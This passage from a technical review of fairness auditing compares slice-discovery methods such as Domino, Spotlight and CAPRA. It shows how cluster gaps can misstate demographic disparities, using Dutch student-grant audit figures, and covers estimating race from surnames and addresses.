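To test the method, the researchers built 1,235 cases with known failing slices from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each slice was rare in the data, went against a misleading correlation or had many wrong labels. Domino, the best method of 2022, found the known slices in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

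### Leaving out the true labels

An auditor of a deployed system often doesn't know the true outcomes yet. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted Domino to this situation by dropping the true label:

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

Forming groups requires only the images and the model's predictions. Measuring accuracy in those groups still requires true labels, but labeling a sample may be enough. For example, a hospital could ask doctors to review 50 images from each group.

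This variant is unsuitable if the bias metric is the decision itself, such as whether a person is flagged. With a large $\gamma$, the algorithm would largely sort people by their flags and so inflate the gap between clusters, as Amsterdam's version of HBAC can do by clustering on errors. Setting $\gamma$ to zero avoids this.

### GEORGE, Spotlight and UDIS

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that clusters each class separately, using the features that the audited model computes just before its decision. GEORGE then trains a new model to do well on the worst cluster. A good reason to use the audited model's own features is that its decision depends only on them, so if its error rates differ between two groups of ill patients, the distribution of features must differ between those groups too.

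However, clustering may not separate groups that differ. Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on a model that recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and the model was right about 40% of those men. One cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of its members. The worst cluster had an accuracy of 57%, so an auditor would have underestimated the problem. When the clustering used embeddings from a general-purpose image network instead, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster, and the worst cluster's accuracy was 34%.

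On the other three datasets, GEORGE worked better with the model's own features. Eyuboglu and colleagues found the opposite on photographs, where general embeddings beat the model's own by nearly 15 points on average. The advantage was much smaller when the failure came from a misleading correlation, presumably because the model's features then encode the misleading attribute. Neither kind of embedding is a safe default, so an auditor should try both.

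Spotlight does not divide all the data into clusters. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region of the embedding space where the model does badly. An item with embedding $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\right),$$

which is 1 at the centre $\mu$ and falls to zero at a distance set by $\tau$. The algorithm moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The weights must add up to a minimum, such as 2% of the images, so that the region cannot shrink to a few outliers. To find further regions, the algorithm discounts the losses it has already covered and searches again.

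In a model that guesses gender from faces, the first three regions Spotlight found contained mostly profile views, young children and shadowed faces. The fourth contained Black faces in poor light and the fifth Asian faces, although Spotlight had no race labels. This is good evidence that Spotlight can reveal ethnic disparities when ethnicity is visible. But the dataset had roughly equal numbers of faces from seven racial categories, so none of these groups was a small minority. d'Eon and colleagues caution that Spotlight can show that a model has a systematic error but cannot prove that it has none.

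*UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least internal variation, whereas HBAC starts with everyone in one cluster and splits it. UDIS then shows the auditor the clusters where the model's accuracy is below two-thirds of its overall accuracy, with heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each decision.

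In one test, Krishnakumar and colleagues planted a link between black hair and smiling in the training data of a smile detector. The detector was 93% accurate overall, but the heatmaps for its least accurate clusters highlighted people's hair. The accuracy cut-off was 62%, so UDIS would not have shown a cluster with 65% accuracy.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Bissoto and colleagues used their variant of Domino to check whether discovered groups reveal more than recorded attributes do. They measured the performance gap, which is the accuracy $M(s)$ of the best group minus that of the worst:

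$$\Delta = \max_s M(s) - \min_s M(s).$$

They also measured purity, the share of a cluster's members that have its most common value of some attribute. Let $n_s$ be the size of group $s$ and $n_{s,a}$ the number of its members with value $a$. For each value, the researchers took the purest group among the set $S_a$ in which that value is the most common, and then averaged over all values:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{s\in S_a}\frac{n_{s,a}}{n_s+c}.$$

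For example, if one group has 80 women and 20 men and another has 30 women and 70 men, the average purity for sex is 75% when $c$ is zero. The constant $c$ stops tiny groups from dominating. With a $c$ of 10, a group of five women would count as 33% pure instead of 100%.

Purity is only meaningful in comparison with the whole dataset. If 90% of all patients are women, a random group will also be about 90% pure. Average purity can also look high if each value has one very pure group, even if the other groups are thoroughly mixed.

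In the first experiment, the researchers planted two artefacts in chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, so they would know the right answer. They added each artefact independently to 60%, 70% or 80% of the images of enlarged hearts and to 40%, 30% or 20% of the others, respectively, so a model could learn to rely on either one. In the test images, each artefact appeared half the time regardless of diagnosis. The researchers treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as unknown. Comparing images with and without lines missed a much larger gap caused by the tag. The discovered groups captured that gap without information about either artefact.

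The second experiment used real images without planted artefacts, with 22,281 X-rays and 68,496 skin lesions in the test sets. The algorithm divided each set into 15 subgroups. Among the X-rays, it consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. Comparisons by 20 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low. Among the skin lesions, one group of 738 had only 5% accuracy.

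The 5% figure is less surprising given how the algorithm formed the groups. Setting $\gamma$ to 50 for these data strongly encouraged it to group images by prediction. Malignant lesions are rare, so almost any group of lesions that the model calls malignant will consist mostly of false alarms. This group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have called about 95% of the benign ones malignant. Groups defined by sex or age mix both predictions, which makes large gaps in accuracy less likely. Grouping by prediction may also account for part of the X-ray result. The comparison also favours the discovered groups because the best and worst of 15 groups will usually differ more than two groups do.

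The discovered groups had low purity for sex, age and ethnicity in the X-rays, and for sex in the skin lesions. The skin lesion groups matched lesion colour and area well, but dividing the images by those features alone did not expose the same disparities. For the X-rays, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images gave similar results, so the poor match with demographics was not simply due to the original CLIP's training on everyday photographs.

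### Tying groups to named attributes

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach with a method called CAPRA. It starts with attributes the auditor cares about, such as age, sex or image quality, and estimates the probability of each one from the image. It corrects these estimates, called proxy axes, using a small set of images with true metadata, and then groups images by the corrected estimates.

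The attribute most closely tied to failure differed between fields. For photographs of the eye, it was age, with a gap of 18.2 points in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses). For skin lesions, it was the location on the body, with a gap of 50.3 points. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues checked how well different groupings matched the main attribute, and how large a performance gap each one showed:

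| | Purity, images alone | Purity, CAPRA | Gap, images alone | Gap, CAPRA | Gap, true metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 0.24 | 0.81 | 38.6 | 19.0 | 4.9 |
| Skin lesions | 0.21 | 0.68 | 51.0 | 10.8 | 33.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.31 | 0.55 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 6.3 |

CAPRA's purity is higher partly because its classifiers learned the attributes' categories, while the image-only clustering did not. The gaps are more informative for an audit than purity is. Image-only clusters overstated the true gap in all three cases. CAPRA's groups overstated it almost fourfold for eye photographs and understated it by two-thirds for skin lesions. Li and colleagues count a smaller gap as better, but an auditor needs the estimate closest to the true gap. Even groups that match an attribute fairly well can produce a badly wrong estimate of the disparity.

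CAPRA also needs demographic records for some of the data, although auditors use clustering because they lack such records. A small labelled share may be enough, since on the eye photographs most of the benefit came from raising it from 2% to 5%. But CAPRA can only find failures along attributes that someone thought to include.

### How often current methods recover known failures

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared their method, CB-SLICE, with five others. CB-SLICE works on models that first predict human-understandable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base their decisions on those concepts. It clusters the model's errors by the concepts most involved in them.

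Each of the four test datasets had two known failing groups: birds on unusual backgrounds; blond men and heavily made-up women; outdoor cats and indoor dogs; and two pairs of handwritten digits. In the table, "top ten" is the percentage of the best-matching cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the failing group, and "all" is the same percentage for the whole cluster. Both are averages over the two groups, for models trained to predict concepts first and decisions afterwards.

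| Method | Birds: top ten / all | Faces: top ten / all | Pets: top ten / all | Digits: top ten / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% / 70% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 76% | 95% / 90% |
| Domino | 72% / 17% | 63% / 45% | 70% / 51% | 44% / 20% |
| GEORGE | 22% / 13% | 49% / 17% | 83% / 69% | 17% / 9% |
| HiBug2 | 20% / 25% | 55% / 51% | 60% / 49% | 50% / 56% |
| Spotlight | 5% / 4% | 0% / 9% | 20% / 10% | 5% / 1% |
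| K-means | 11% / 3% | 17% / 13% | 21% / 16% | 5% / 8% |

HiBug2 generates descriptive attributes for the images and checks the model's performance on combinations of them.

The whole cluster matters more to an auditor than its most typical examples, because the cluster gap is an average over all members. For the bird images, 72% of Domino's most typical examples belonged to the failing group, but only 17% of the cluster did. Someone who looked at ten typical examples would probably be confident, but mistaken, that most of the cluster belonged to that group.

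CB-SLICE does much better on this measure, but it needs true labels and a list of annotated concepts, which few auditors have. For the birds, the list contained 112 body-part descriptions plus the background. If no concept describes what a failing group has in common, the method will probably miss that group. Because CB-SLICE clusters only mistakes, an auditor must assign the correctly classified items to clusters before calculating an error rate.

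The rankings also depend on the test. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran several methods on 886 cases from a public benchmark. Spotlight's top-ten share was 29% to 43%, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. This difference is far smaller than the one Konforti and colleagues found. Neither comparison used failing groups defined by ethnicity or religion, so the figures do not show how often these methods would find such groups.

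### Text

The same methods work on text once a language model has turned it into embeddings. d'Eon and colleagues applied Spotlight to a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using 20,000 reviews. They struggled to see a pattern by reading the most typical reviews in each region, so they compared word frequencies. The first region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because its training data were in English. Language is an obvious proxy for national or ethnic origin, though it isn't a demographic record.

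Yu and colleagues examined a classifier that detects toxic comments. It recognised 61% of toxic comments overall, but only 25% of those in the slice they discovered. They had ChatGPT compare ten comments from the slice with ten other toxic comments, and checked its description themselves. Most comments in the slice took a positive attitude towards minority groups. This pattern concerns what the comments say, not who wrote them, so the classifier may miss abusive comments that defend minorities without treating minority authors any differently.

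### When a non-demographic finding is useful

A hospital that wants a safe model benefits from finding a group of X-rays on which the model is less than 60% accurate, whoever the patients are. Staff can review those images by hand or collect more training data like them. Low purity for ethnicity is therefore not a defect in such an audit. Yu and colleagues object to judging slices by existing metadata because a method then gets no credit for finding a real failure that nobody had recorded. Their alternative, manifold compactness, links each item to its nearest neighbours and calculates the average number of links inside the slice. It measures how similar the members are without using labels, but it does not identify their demographic group.

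For an audit of discrimination, the same finding can at most suggest where to look for a group disparity. Suppose a model is right about 60% of images from portable machines and 90% of the rest. If 20% of one ethnic group's images come from portable machines, compared with 5% of another's, that difference alone makes the model 4.5 percentage points less accurate for the first group. An auditor could check whether ethnicity is linked to a low-accuracy cluster by collecting ethnicity data for a sample of patients inside and outside it.

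Clusters that show no demographic pattern are also weak evidence that there is no demographic disparity. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings learned from web data may reflect social biases, and ask whether underrepresented groups are less likely to show up as failing slices. Krishnakumar and colleagues leave open how often the failures that UDIS finds match known cultural biases. Bissoto and colleagues could check their groups against recorded sex, age and ethnicity. An auditor who found the same 15 groups without those records would have good reason to fix the X-ray model, but could not conclude that it treats ethnic groups equally.

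## When differences between clusters misstate differences between demographic groups

The distance between a cluster gap and a group gap depends on how unevenly the groups fall into the clusters and on how differently the system treats them inside the same cluster. A short calculation separates these two effects. Let $\pi_{gk}$ be the share of group $g$ that is in cluster $k$, and $r_{gk}$ the rate at which the system treats those people adversely, for example by flagging them. The group's overall adverse rate is then

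$$R_g = \sum_k \pi_{gk}\, r_{gk}.$$

If 70% of a group's members are in a cluster where the system flags 10% of them, and the other 30% are in a cluster where it flags 40% of them, the group's overall flag rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

To compare groups $a$ and $b$, let $r_k$ be the adverse rate of everyone in cluster $k$, $s_k$ the share of the cluster that belongs to $b$, and $d_k = r_{bk} - r_{ak}$ the gap between the groups inside the cluster. The cluster's rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so $r_{bk} = r_k + (1-s_k)d_k$ and $r_{ak} = r_k - s_k d_k$. Putting these into the formula for each group and subtracting gives

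$$R_b - R_a = \underbrace{\sum_k (\pi_{bk}-\pi_{ak})\, r_k}_{\text{between clusters}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, d_k}_{\text{within clusters}}, \qquad w_k = \pi_{bk}(1-s_k)+\pi_{ak}s_k.$$

The between-cluster part is large if one group is much more common in the clusters with high adverse rates. The within-cluster part is large if the system treats the two groups differently in clusters that contain many members of both. In a cluster that contains only one group, $w_k$ is zero.

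An auditor without demographic labels knows only the cluster rates $r_k$ and the cluster sizes in the formula. Official statistics can sometimes supply each cluster's demographic composition, which is enough to calculate the between-cluster part. The within-cluster gaps $d_k$ stay unknown unless someone links group membership to outcomes.

The ten claimants from the first section illustrate both parts of the gap. The rule flagged 80% of the recent movers and nobody else. Four of the five members of group B were recent movers, compared with one of the five members of group A, so the between-cluster part is (0.8 − 0.2) × 80 = 48 points. Among the recent movers, however, the rule flagged three of the four members of B and the only member of A, a gap of 25 points in the other direction. That cluster's weight is 0.32, so the within-cluster part is 0.32 × (−25) = −8 points. The two parts add up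 to the true group gap of 40 points.

With two clusters, the between-cluster part of the group difference is the cluster gap multiplied by the difference between the proportions of each group that fall in the worse cluster. The cluster gap therefore overstates this part unless the clusters separate the groups perfectly. The within-cluster part can raise or lower the total group difference, or reverse its sign.

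### The Dutch figures

In the Dutch audit, which clustered students by education, age and distance from their parents, Holstege and colleagues published the rate and estimated composition of each cluster. These figures imply that the groups were distributed as follows in 2014:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Where students with a non-European background were | 14% | 51% | 35% |
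| Where other students were | 29% | 59% | 12% |

If the rule had treated the two groups equally within each cluster, it would have classified about 27.7% of students with a non-European background and about 18.0% of other students as high risk. The gap between the groups would have been close to 10 points, even though the gap between the best and worst clusters was 47 points.

The real rates were about 37% and 16%, according to the totals that Algorithm Audit published. The same calculation for 2019, when there were only two clusters, gives a similar pattern:

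| Gap in percentage points | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the best and worst clusters | 47 | 29 |
| Between the groups, if treatment inside clusters were equal | 10 | 6 |
| Between the groups, actual | 21 | 14 |

The raw cluster gap was about twice the group gap in both years. Even a careful auditor who obtained the official statistics and corrected the raw gap for the composition of the clusters would have estimated the group gap at less than half its actual size.

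The missing 11 points in 2014 came from differences within clusters. On average, the rule classified students with a non-European background as high risk about 12 points more often than other students in the same cluster. The rule didn't use students' background, but each cluster contained many of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance, which the rule scored very differently. Within most types of education, students with a non-European background tended to live closer to their parents, so they more often had the high-scoring combinations. If every combination had been its own cluster, almost all of the group gap would have appeared between clusters.

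Finer clusters would have helped less with the decisions of DUO's staff, who also considered information beyond those three characteristics. Treating the high, low and unknown risk categories as three clusters shows how much a grouping can miss here. In 2014, staff selected students with a non-European background for checks about 3 percentage points more often than other students, but differences between the risk categories account for only about 0.7 of those points. The rest arose within the categories. Among high-risk students, for example, staff selected about 11.5% of those with a non-European background and 2.3% of the others.

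### Equal clusters and reversed gaps

A system can treat two groups very differently without producing any cluster gap. Suppose there are two clusters, and half of each belongs to group B. In both clusters, the system flags 30% of the members of B and 10% of everyone else. Each cluster has a flag rate of 20%, so the cluster gap is zero, but the group gap is 20 points. Collecting more data would not help a test of the cluster gap detect this disparity, because the clusters' flag rates do not differ.

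The two gaps can also point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Members of B | Flagged | Members of A | Flagged | Cluster's flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster X | 80 | 24 | 20 | 14 | 38% |
| Cluster Y | 20 | 2 | 80 | 16 | 18% |
| Both | 100 | 26 | 100 | 30 | |

Comparing clusters can give the wrong sign for a group disparity, even when a cluster has high purity. Suppose cluster X has more than twice the flag rate of cluster Y, and 80% of its members belong to group B. The system can still flag 30% of A and 26% of B overall, because it flags members of A more often than members of B in both clusters. An auditor who knew only the clusters' flag rates and X's composition would almost certainly report a disparity against B.

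### Conditions that cause the error

Clustering cannot separate a group if the recorded features are unrelated to group membership. This matters less when the system bases its decisions on those same features, because its decisions will also be unrelated to group membership. It matters more when the system, or staff, have information that the auditor lacks. For example, an automated phone line might fail 40% of callers with a foreign accent and 10% of other callers, while the auditor clusters callers by the product they own and how long they have been customers. If a tenth of the callers in every cluster have a foreign accent, every cluster has a failure rate of 13%. The audit then misses the 30-point gap between the groups, because the auditor did not record the voices that the system processed. Accuracy gaps can arise even when the system and the auditor have the same features, since the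 groups may differ in their true outcomes.

Clustering can hide a disparity affecting a small group even if the features reflect membership. Suppose 100,000 people are divided into ten equal clusters, and the system flags 60% of a 500-person minority and 10% of everyone else. If the minority is spread evenly, every cluster has a rate of 10.25%. If the algorithm puts all 500 in the same cluster, that cluster's rate is still only 12.5%, because the other 9,500 people in it are flagged at 10%. The gap between clusters is then 2.5 points, although the gap between groups is 50. With 10,000 people in the cluster, the 2.5-point gap would easily pass a significance test, but an auditor might reasonably dismiss it as too small to matter.

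Clusters may instead reflect the difficulty of people's cases. For example, a tax office's help service might answer 5% of simple questions wrongly and 35% of questions about inheritance. Clustering the questions would show a 30-point gap even if every demographic group asked about inheritance equally often and received equally good answers. If 20% of one group's questions and 10% of another's were about inheritance, the gap between the groups would be three points. To decide whether that gap counts as unequal treatment, an auditor would need to compare people who ask the same thing. Looking for the worst-treated people also tends to select hard cases. Wang and colleagues warn that the "least advantaged group" in a classification task may consist mostly of cases that the model got wrong, so that improving results for that group might do little for any disadvantaged community.

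Biased outcome records are a different problem for the audit, because even perfect demographic labels would not correct them. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 people in each of two clusters, and 50 of those flagged in the first cluster are fraudulent, compared with 40 in the second. If staff wrongly refuse ten of the honest people flagged in the second cluster, and the organisation counts every refusal as a correct flag, the model appears to be right half the time in both clusters, despite a real difference of ten percentage points.

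A metric can also miss disparities that arose earlier in the process. Algorithm Audit found that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. An audit that clustered objectors by their features and compared success rates would probably have found no disparity. But in 2014, 85.2% of the objectors had a non-European background, compared with 22% of all grant recipients, because the earlier stages had singled these students out. Visits to students with a non-European background also found misuse more often than visits to others did. Yet a student from this group was three times as likely as a student of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found none. The share of visits that find misuse and the share of students who receive a visit that finds none therefore give opposite impressions of which group was treated worse.

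The number of clusters also matters. The Dutch audit used too few clusters to capture most of the group gap. With too many, an algorithm may split a badly treated group into clusters that are too small to test. If the system flags 30% of a group of 1,000 and 20% of a much larger population, the difference is clearly significant, with a $z$ of about 8. If the algorithm splits that group into 20 clusters of 50, each with the same 30% rate, $z$ falls to about 1.8 in each, and none of the differences would be significant, even before a correction for multiple tests.

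### Whether algorithms recover attributes that nobody gave them

How often these conditions occur depends partly on whether unsupervised methods organise people by demographic attributes. The strongest positive result comes from Bingham and colleagues' SOMtime method, which fits self-organizing maps to data that excludes the attribute of interest. They used answers to 22 questions about ethics and morals from surveys in five countries. No single question correlated with age at more than 0.35, but one coordinate of the map had correlations with age ranging from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada, so weak traces of an attribute in many features can evidently add up to a strong one.

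An ordinary clustering audit probably would not benefit from this. The coordinate is the distance between a person's answers and the nearest prototype on the map. The map had roughly 195,000 prototypes for the 4,018 Canadians, whereas an ordinary audit divides people into a few clusters. K-means applied to the survey answers would have no such coordinate. Bingham and colleagues also recognised the coordinate as a measure of age by comparing it with people's ages. An auditor without those ages would have had to guess what the pattern was. The researchers tested only attributes with a natural order, such as age and income, and note that race and gender would require different measures.

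Five methods that are more common did much worse on the same data. For the Romanian survey, a linear model could not predict age at all from the embeddings that three of them produced. Autoencoders are neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The largest one reconstructed the Canadian answers almost perfectly, but the correlation between its embedding and age was at most 0.42. An embedding can therefore retain nearly all the information in the data without placing people of similar ages together. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which people vary most, so it may also discard the trace of a protected attribute before clustering begins if that trace lies in many small variations.

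For comparison, the three Dutch clusters predicted whether a student had a non-European background with a correlation of about 0.26. This follows from the weights $w_k$ in the decomposition, which add up to 1 if every cluster has the same mix of groups and to 0 if every cluster contains only one group. For the Dutch clusters they add up to 0.93, so the clusters explained only about 7% of the variation in background. Someone who heard that the worst cluster had four times the best cluster's share of non-European students would probably guess a much higher figure.

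Another proposal is to group people by a model's gradients instead of their features. A gradient is the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters that one person's data would cause in training. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, argue that gradients reveal demographic groups better than features do, because they also reflect how wrong the model is about each person. For the last layer of the model, they use

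$$g = z(x)\,|\hat y - y|,$$

where $z(x)$ is the model's internal representation of the person, $\hat y$ its prediction and $y$ the true outcome.

The theoretical argument has two weaknesses. The method multiplies the features by the error to get a gradient, which can destroy information, but the proof treats them as two separate pieces of information, which together can't reveal less about a group than one alone. If the model is confidently right about two people, both have a gradient close to zero, however different they are. A later step also assumes that the model's internal representation correlates with the group more strongly than the original features do, which is a large part of what the argument needed to prove.

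The direct evidence is one plot of gradients for White, Black and Hispanic intensive care patients. The Hispanic patients, the smallest of the three groups, lie close together in that plot, whereas all three groups are thoroughly mixed in a plot of the patients' features. Luo and colleagues give no measure of purity, so it's hard to tell how well a clustering algorithm would separate the groups.

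Their other experiments test whether gradients help to train a fairer model, so they give only indirect evidence about whether gradients help to find groups. The method connects each person to others with similar gradients in a graph, and gives more weight in training to people the model serves badly. For the hospital data, the measured disparity between groups was 19.0% with the full method, 20.1% without gradients and 24.3% without the graph. Most of the benefit thus came from the graph, which shares weights between similar people. A rival method that clusters people by their features did not reduce the disparity (30.0%, compared with 29.3% for an untreated model). Its clusters may have barely overlapped with the demographic groups, though there could be other reasons.

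Gradients would also create problems in an audit. Calculating them requires the true outcomes and access to the model's internals. Because the formula includes the model's error, clustering by gradient will tend to group together people for whom the model is wrong. This would inflate the accuracy gaps between clusters, as in Amsterdam's version of HBAC.

The evidence suggests that features often contain traces of protected attributes, but that standard clustering methods do not reliably group people by those attributes. For example, Bissoto and colleagues found that X-ray clusters had low purity for sex, age and ethnicity. An auditor should therefore check in each dataset whether the clusters align with demographic groups.

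### Checks an auditor can run

A significance test on held-out data can't replace these checks, because it tests only the difference between clusters. The difference between the worst Dutch cluster and the other students was real, with a p-value below $10^{-16}$, but the test didn't measure the size of the difference between demographic groups.

An organisation can check a clustering audit without sensitive data by hiding an attribute it already holds. DWP, for example, knows claimants' ages and has measured a large disparity for those aged 55 to 65. It could remove age from the features, cluster the claimants, and see whether the disparity reappears between clusters. If it does not, there is little reason to expect the same features to expose a disparity by religion. Finding the disparity would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a map can recover some attributes better than others.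 In the American census data that Bingham and colleagues used, a single map recovered age with a correlation of 0.83 but capital gains with only 0.43.

Auditors can also test the audit by planting a disparity in a copy of the data. They choose a few hundred people who could plausibly form a minority, such as speakers of one language in a few towns, and change some of their outcomes from good to bad. Then they rerun the whole audit and see whether it finds these people. Repeating this with groups of different sizes shows roughly how large a disparity could go unnoticed.

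An auditor can look for hidden differences inside a cluster by fitting a small decision tree that predicts the outcome from its members' features. In the worst Dutch cluster, such a tree would quickly have shown that distance from the parents separated many high-risk students from the rest. If the tree predicts well, that suggests the cluster combines people whom the system treats differently, and it may conceal a group gap. Poor predictions are less informative, because the system may rely on information the auditor lacks.

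If official statistics reveal the composition of the clusters, the auditor can calculate the between-cluster part of the gap and repeat the calculation with more and smaller clusters. If the estimate keeps growing, this suggests that the original clusters were too coarse. The auditor should also calculate the largest gap the figures allow in each direction, by assigning as many of each cluster's flags as possible to one group and then to the other. For the three Dutch clusters in 2014, the gap could have been anywhere from 87 points against students with a non-European background to 25 points in their favour. Both extremes are implausible, but the range shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about treatment within the clusters.

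The best check is to learn the group membership of a random sample of people, where the law allows it. In a random sample of 1,000 Dutch students with known risk categories, about 190 would have had a non-European background. Comparing their rate with that of the other 810 would have given the group gap to within about seven points either way. The true gap was 21 points, but the clusters and complete official statistics on their composition implied a gap of only 10. The sample would also let the auditor estimate the gaps inside clusters, although less precisely.

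Such a sample is random only if most people answer. Members of a group who have had trouble with the system may be less willing to state their ethnicity, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The auditor can partly test for this, because the organisation knows whom it flagged. If the flag rate among people who answered differs clearly from that among people who did not, the sample is not representative.

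## Estimating group membership from names, addresses and writing

The main alternative to clustering is to estimate each person's demographic group and compare outcomes between the estimated groups. These groups are already named, so the auditor doesn't need to work out what the members of a cluster have in common. But some of the estimates will be wrong, and the errors often depend on things that also affect the outcome, such as where someone lives.

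### Surnames and addresses

The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), comes from American research on racial disparities in health care. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the calculation. Let $a_r$ be the share of people with the surname who belong to group $r$, and $b_r$ the share of that whole group that lives in the person's area. The probability that the person belongs to group $r$ is then

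$$\frac{a_r\,b_r}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k},$$

where the sum runs over all the groups.

About 73% of Americans called Smith are white, according to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Suppose a Smith lives in an area that is home to 3 of every million white adults and 24 of every million other adults. If all other groups count as one category, the probability that this person is white is

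$$\frac{0.73\times 3}{0.73\times 3+0.27\times 24}\approx 25\%.$$

The surname Smith raised the probability only slightly, since the area's population is about 20% white. White people make up 67% of American adults, so Smith is hardly more common among them than among everyone else. A more distinctive surname would change the probability more.

BISG assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other violate this assumption. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) mentions a proposed improvement that counts surnames and locations jointly in voter files. The census list of surnames also leaves out about 10% of the population. The CFPB drops these people from its analysis, while *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026)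 proposes estimating their race from an embedding of the surname.

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. The correlation between the estimated probability and the reported group was 0.83 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 0.81 for Hispanic, 0.77 for white and 0.70 for Black applicants. The three Dutch clusters in the previous section had a correlation of only about 0.26 with students' backgrounds. But BISG was almost useless for American Indians and Alaska Natives (0.06), and it does not estimate religion or disability. British and Dutch auditors could not simply copy BISG, because it requires tables of surnames and addresses by race. Few countries have such tables, so people mostly use BISG in the United States, as *ℓBISG* (2026) points out.

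The CFPB relied on BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million in 2013. Critics doubted that estimated race could support such a penalty. According to Auto Finance News, Marc Elliott, who helped create the method, said it was meant to compare large groups, not to guess an individual's race. Comparing groups is easier because some, but not all, individual errors cancel out.

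### Why assigning people to their likeliest group biases the gap

Auditors often turn the probabilities into definite labels by assigning people to a group if their probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50% or 80%. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use an invented lender to show how this can exaggerate a disparity. A rich neighbourhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and a poor one has 30 members of A and 70 of B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who estimates group membership from addresses with a 50% threshold will label everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The estimated gap is therefore 100 points, which is the gap between the neighbourhoods (in effect, clusters) rather than between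 the groups.

Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate, which counts each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. If $m_i$ is 1 when the lender approves person $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{iu}$ is the probability that this person belongs to group $u$, the group's estimated approval rate is

$$\hat R_u=\frac{\sum_i p_{iu}\,m_i}{\sum_i p_{iu}}.$$

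This gives the correct gap of 40 points for the first lender. But it recovers only the between-cluster part of the group gap, so it misses any difference in how the lender treats neighbours from different groups. A second invented lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points in favour of A, but the weighted estimate is about 18 points and the threshold estimate is 46.

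Chen and colleagues then estimated race from census tracts (small areas) for about 17 million real mortgage applications. Classifying applicants by threshold exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the exaggeration and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%. The weighted method underestimated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

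The CFPB uses probabilities directly and warned that thresholds might make disparities look smaller. In its mortgage data, 11,073 applicants had reported being Hispanic, but an 80% threshold classified only 8,314 as Hispanic, including 1,084 who had not reported being Hispanic.

More recently, Xin and colleagues showed that estimating race can overstate or understate a gap between groups. They took about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, assigned each one the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex, and estimated race from first names, surnames and addresses. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. When each voter was assigned their most likely estimated race, the gap was $3.42. Classification errors unrelated to premiums would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but these errors were related to premiums.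 A white voter whom the method labels Black probably lives in an area with many Black residents, where premiums may be higher for everyone. The method understated the gap between Asian and white voters, giving $1.77 instead of $2.04.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

A single estimate of the gap always depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, give a general way to calculate the range of gaps that the data allow, as the previous section did for the Dutch clusters. They combine a dataset that contains outcomes and proxies with another that contains proxies and group membership. For each neighbourhood, this tells the auditor how many people the lender approved and how many belong to group B, but not how many approved people belong to B. If $n$ people live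 there, the lender approved $p$ of them and $s$ belong to B, then

$$\max(0,\;p+s-n)\;\le\;\text{approved members of B}\;\le\;\min(p,\;s).$$

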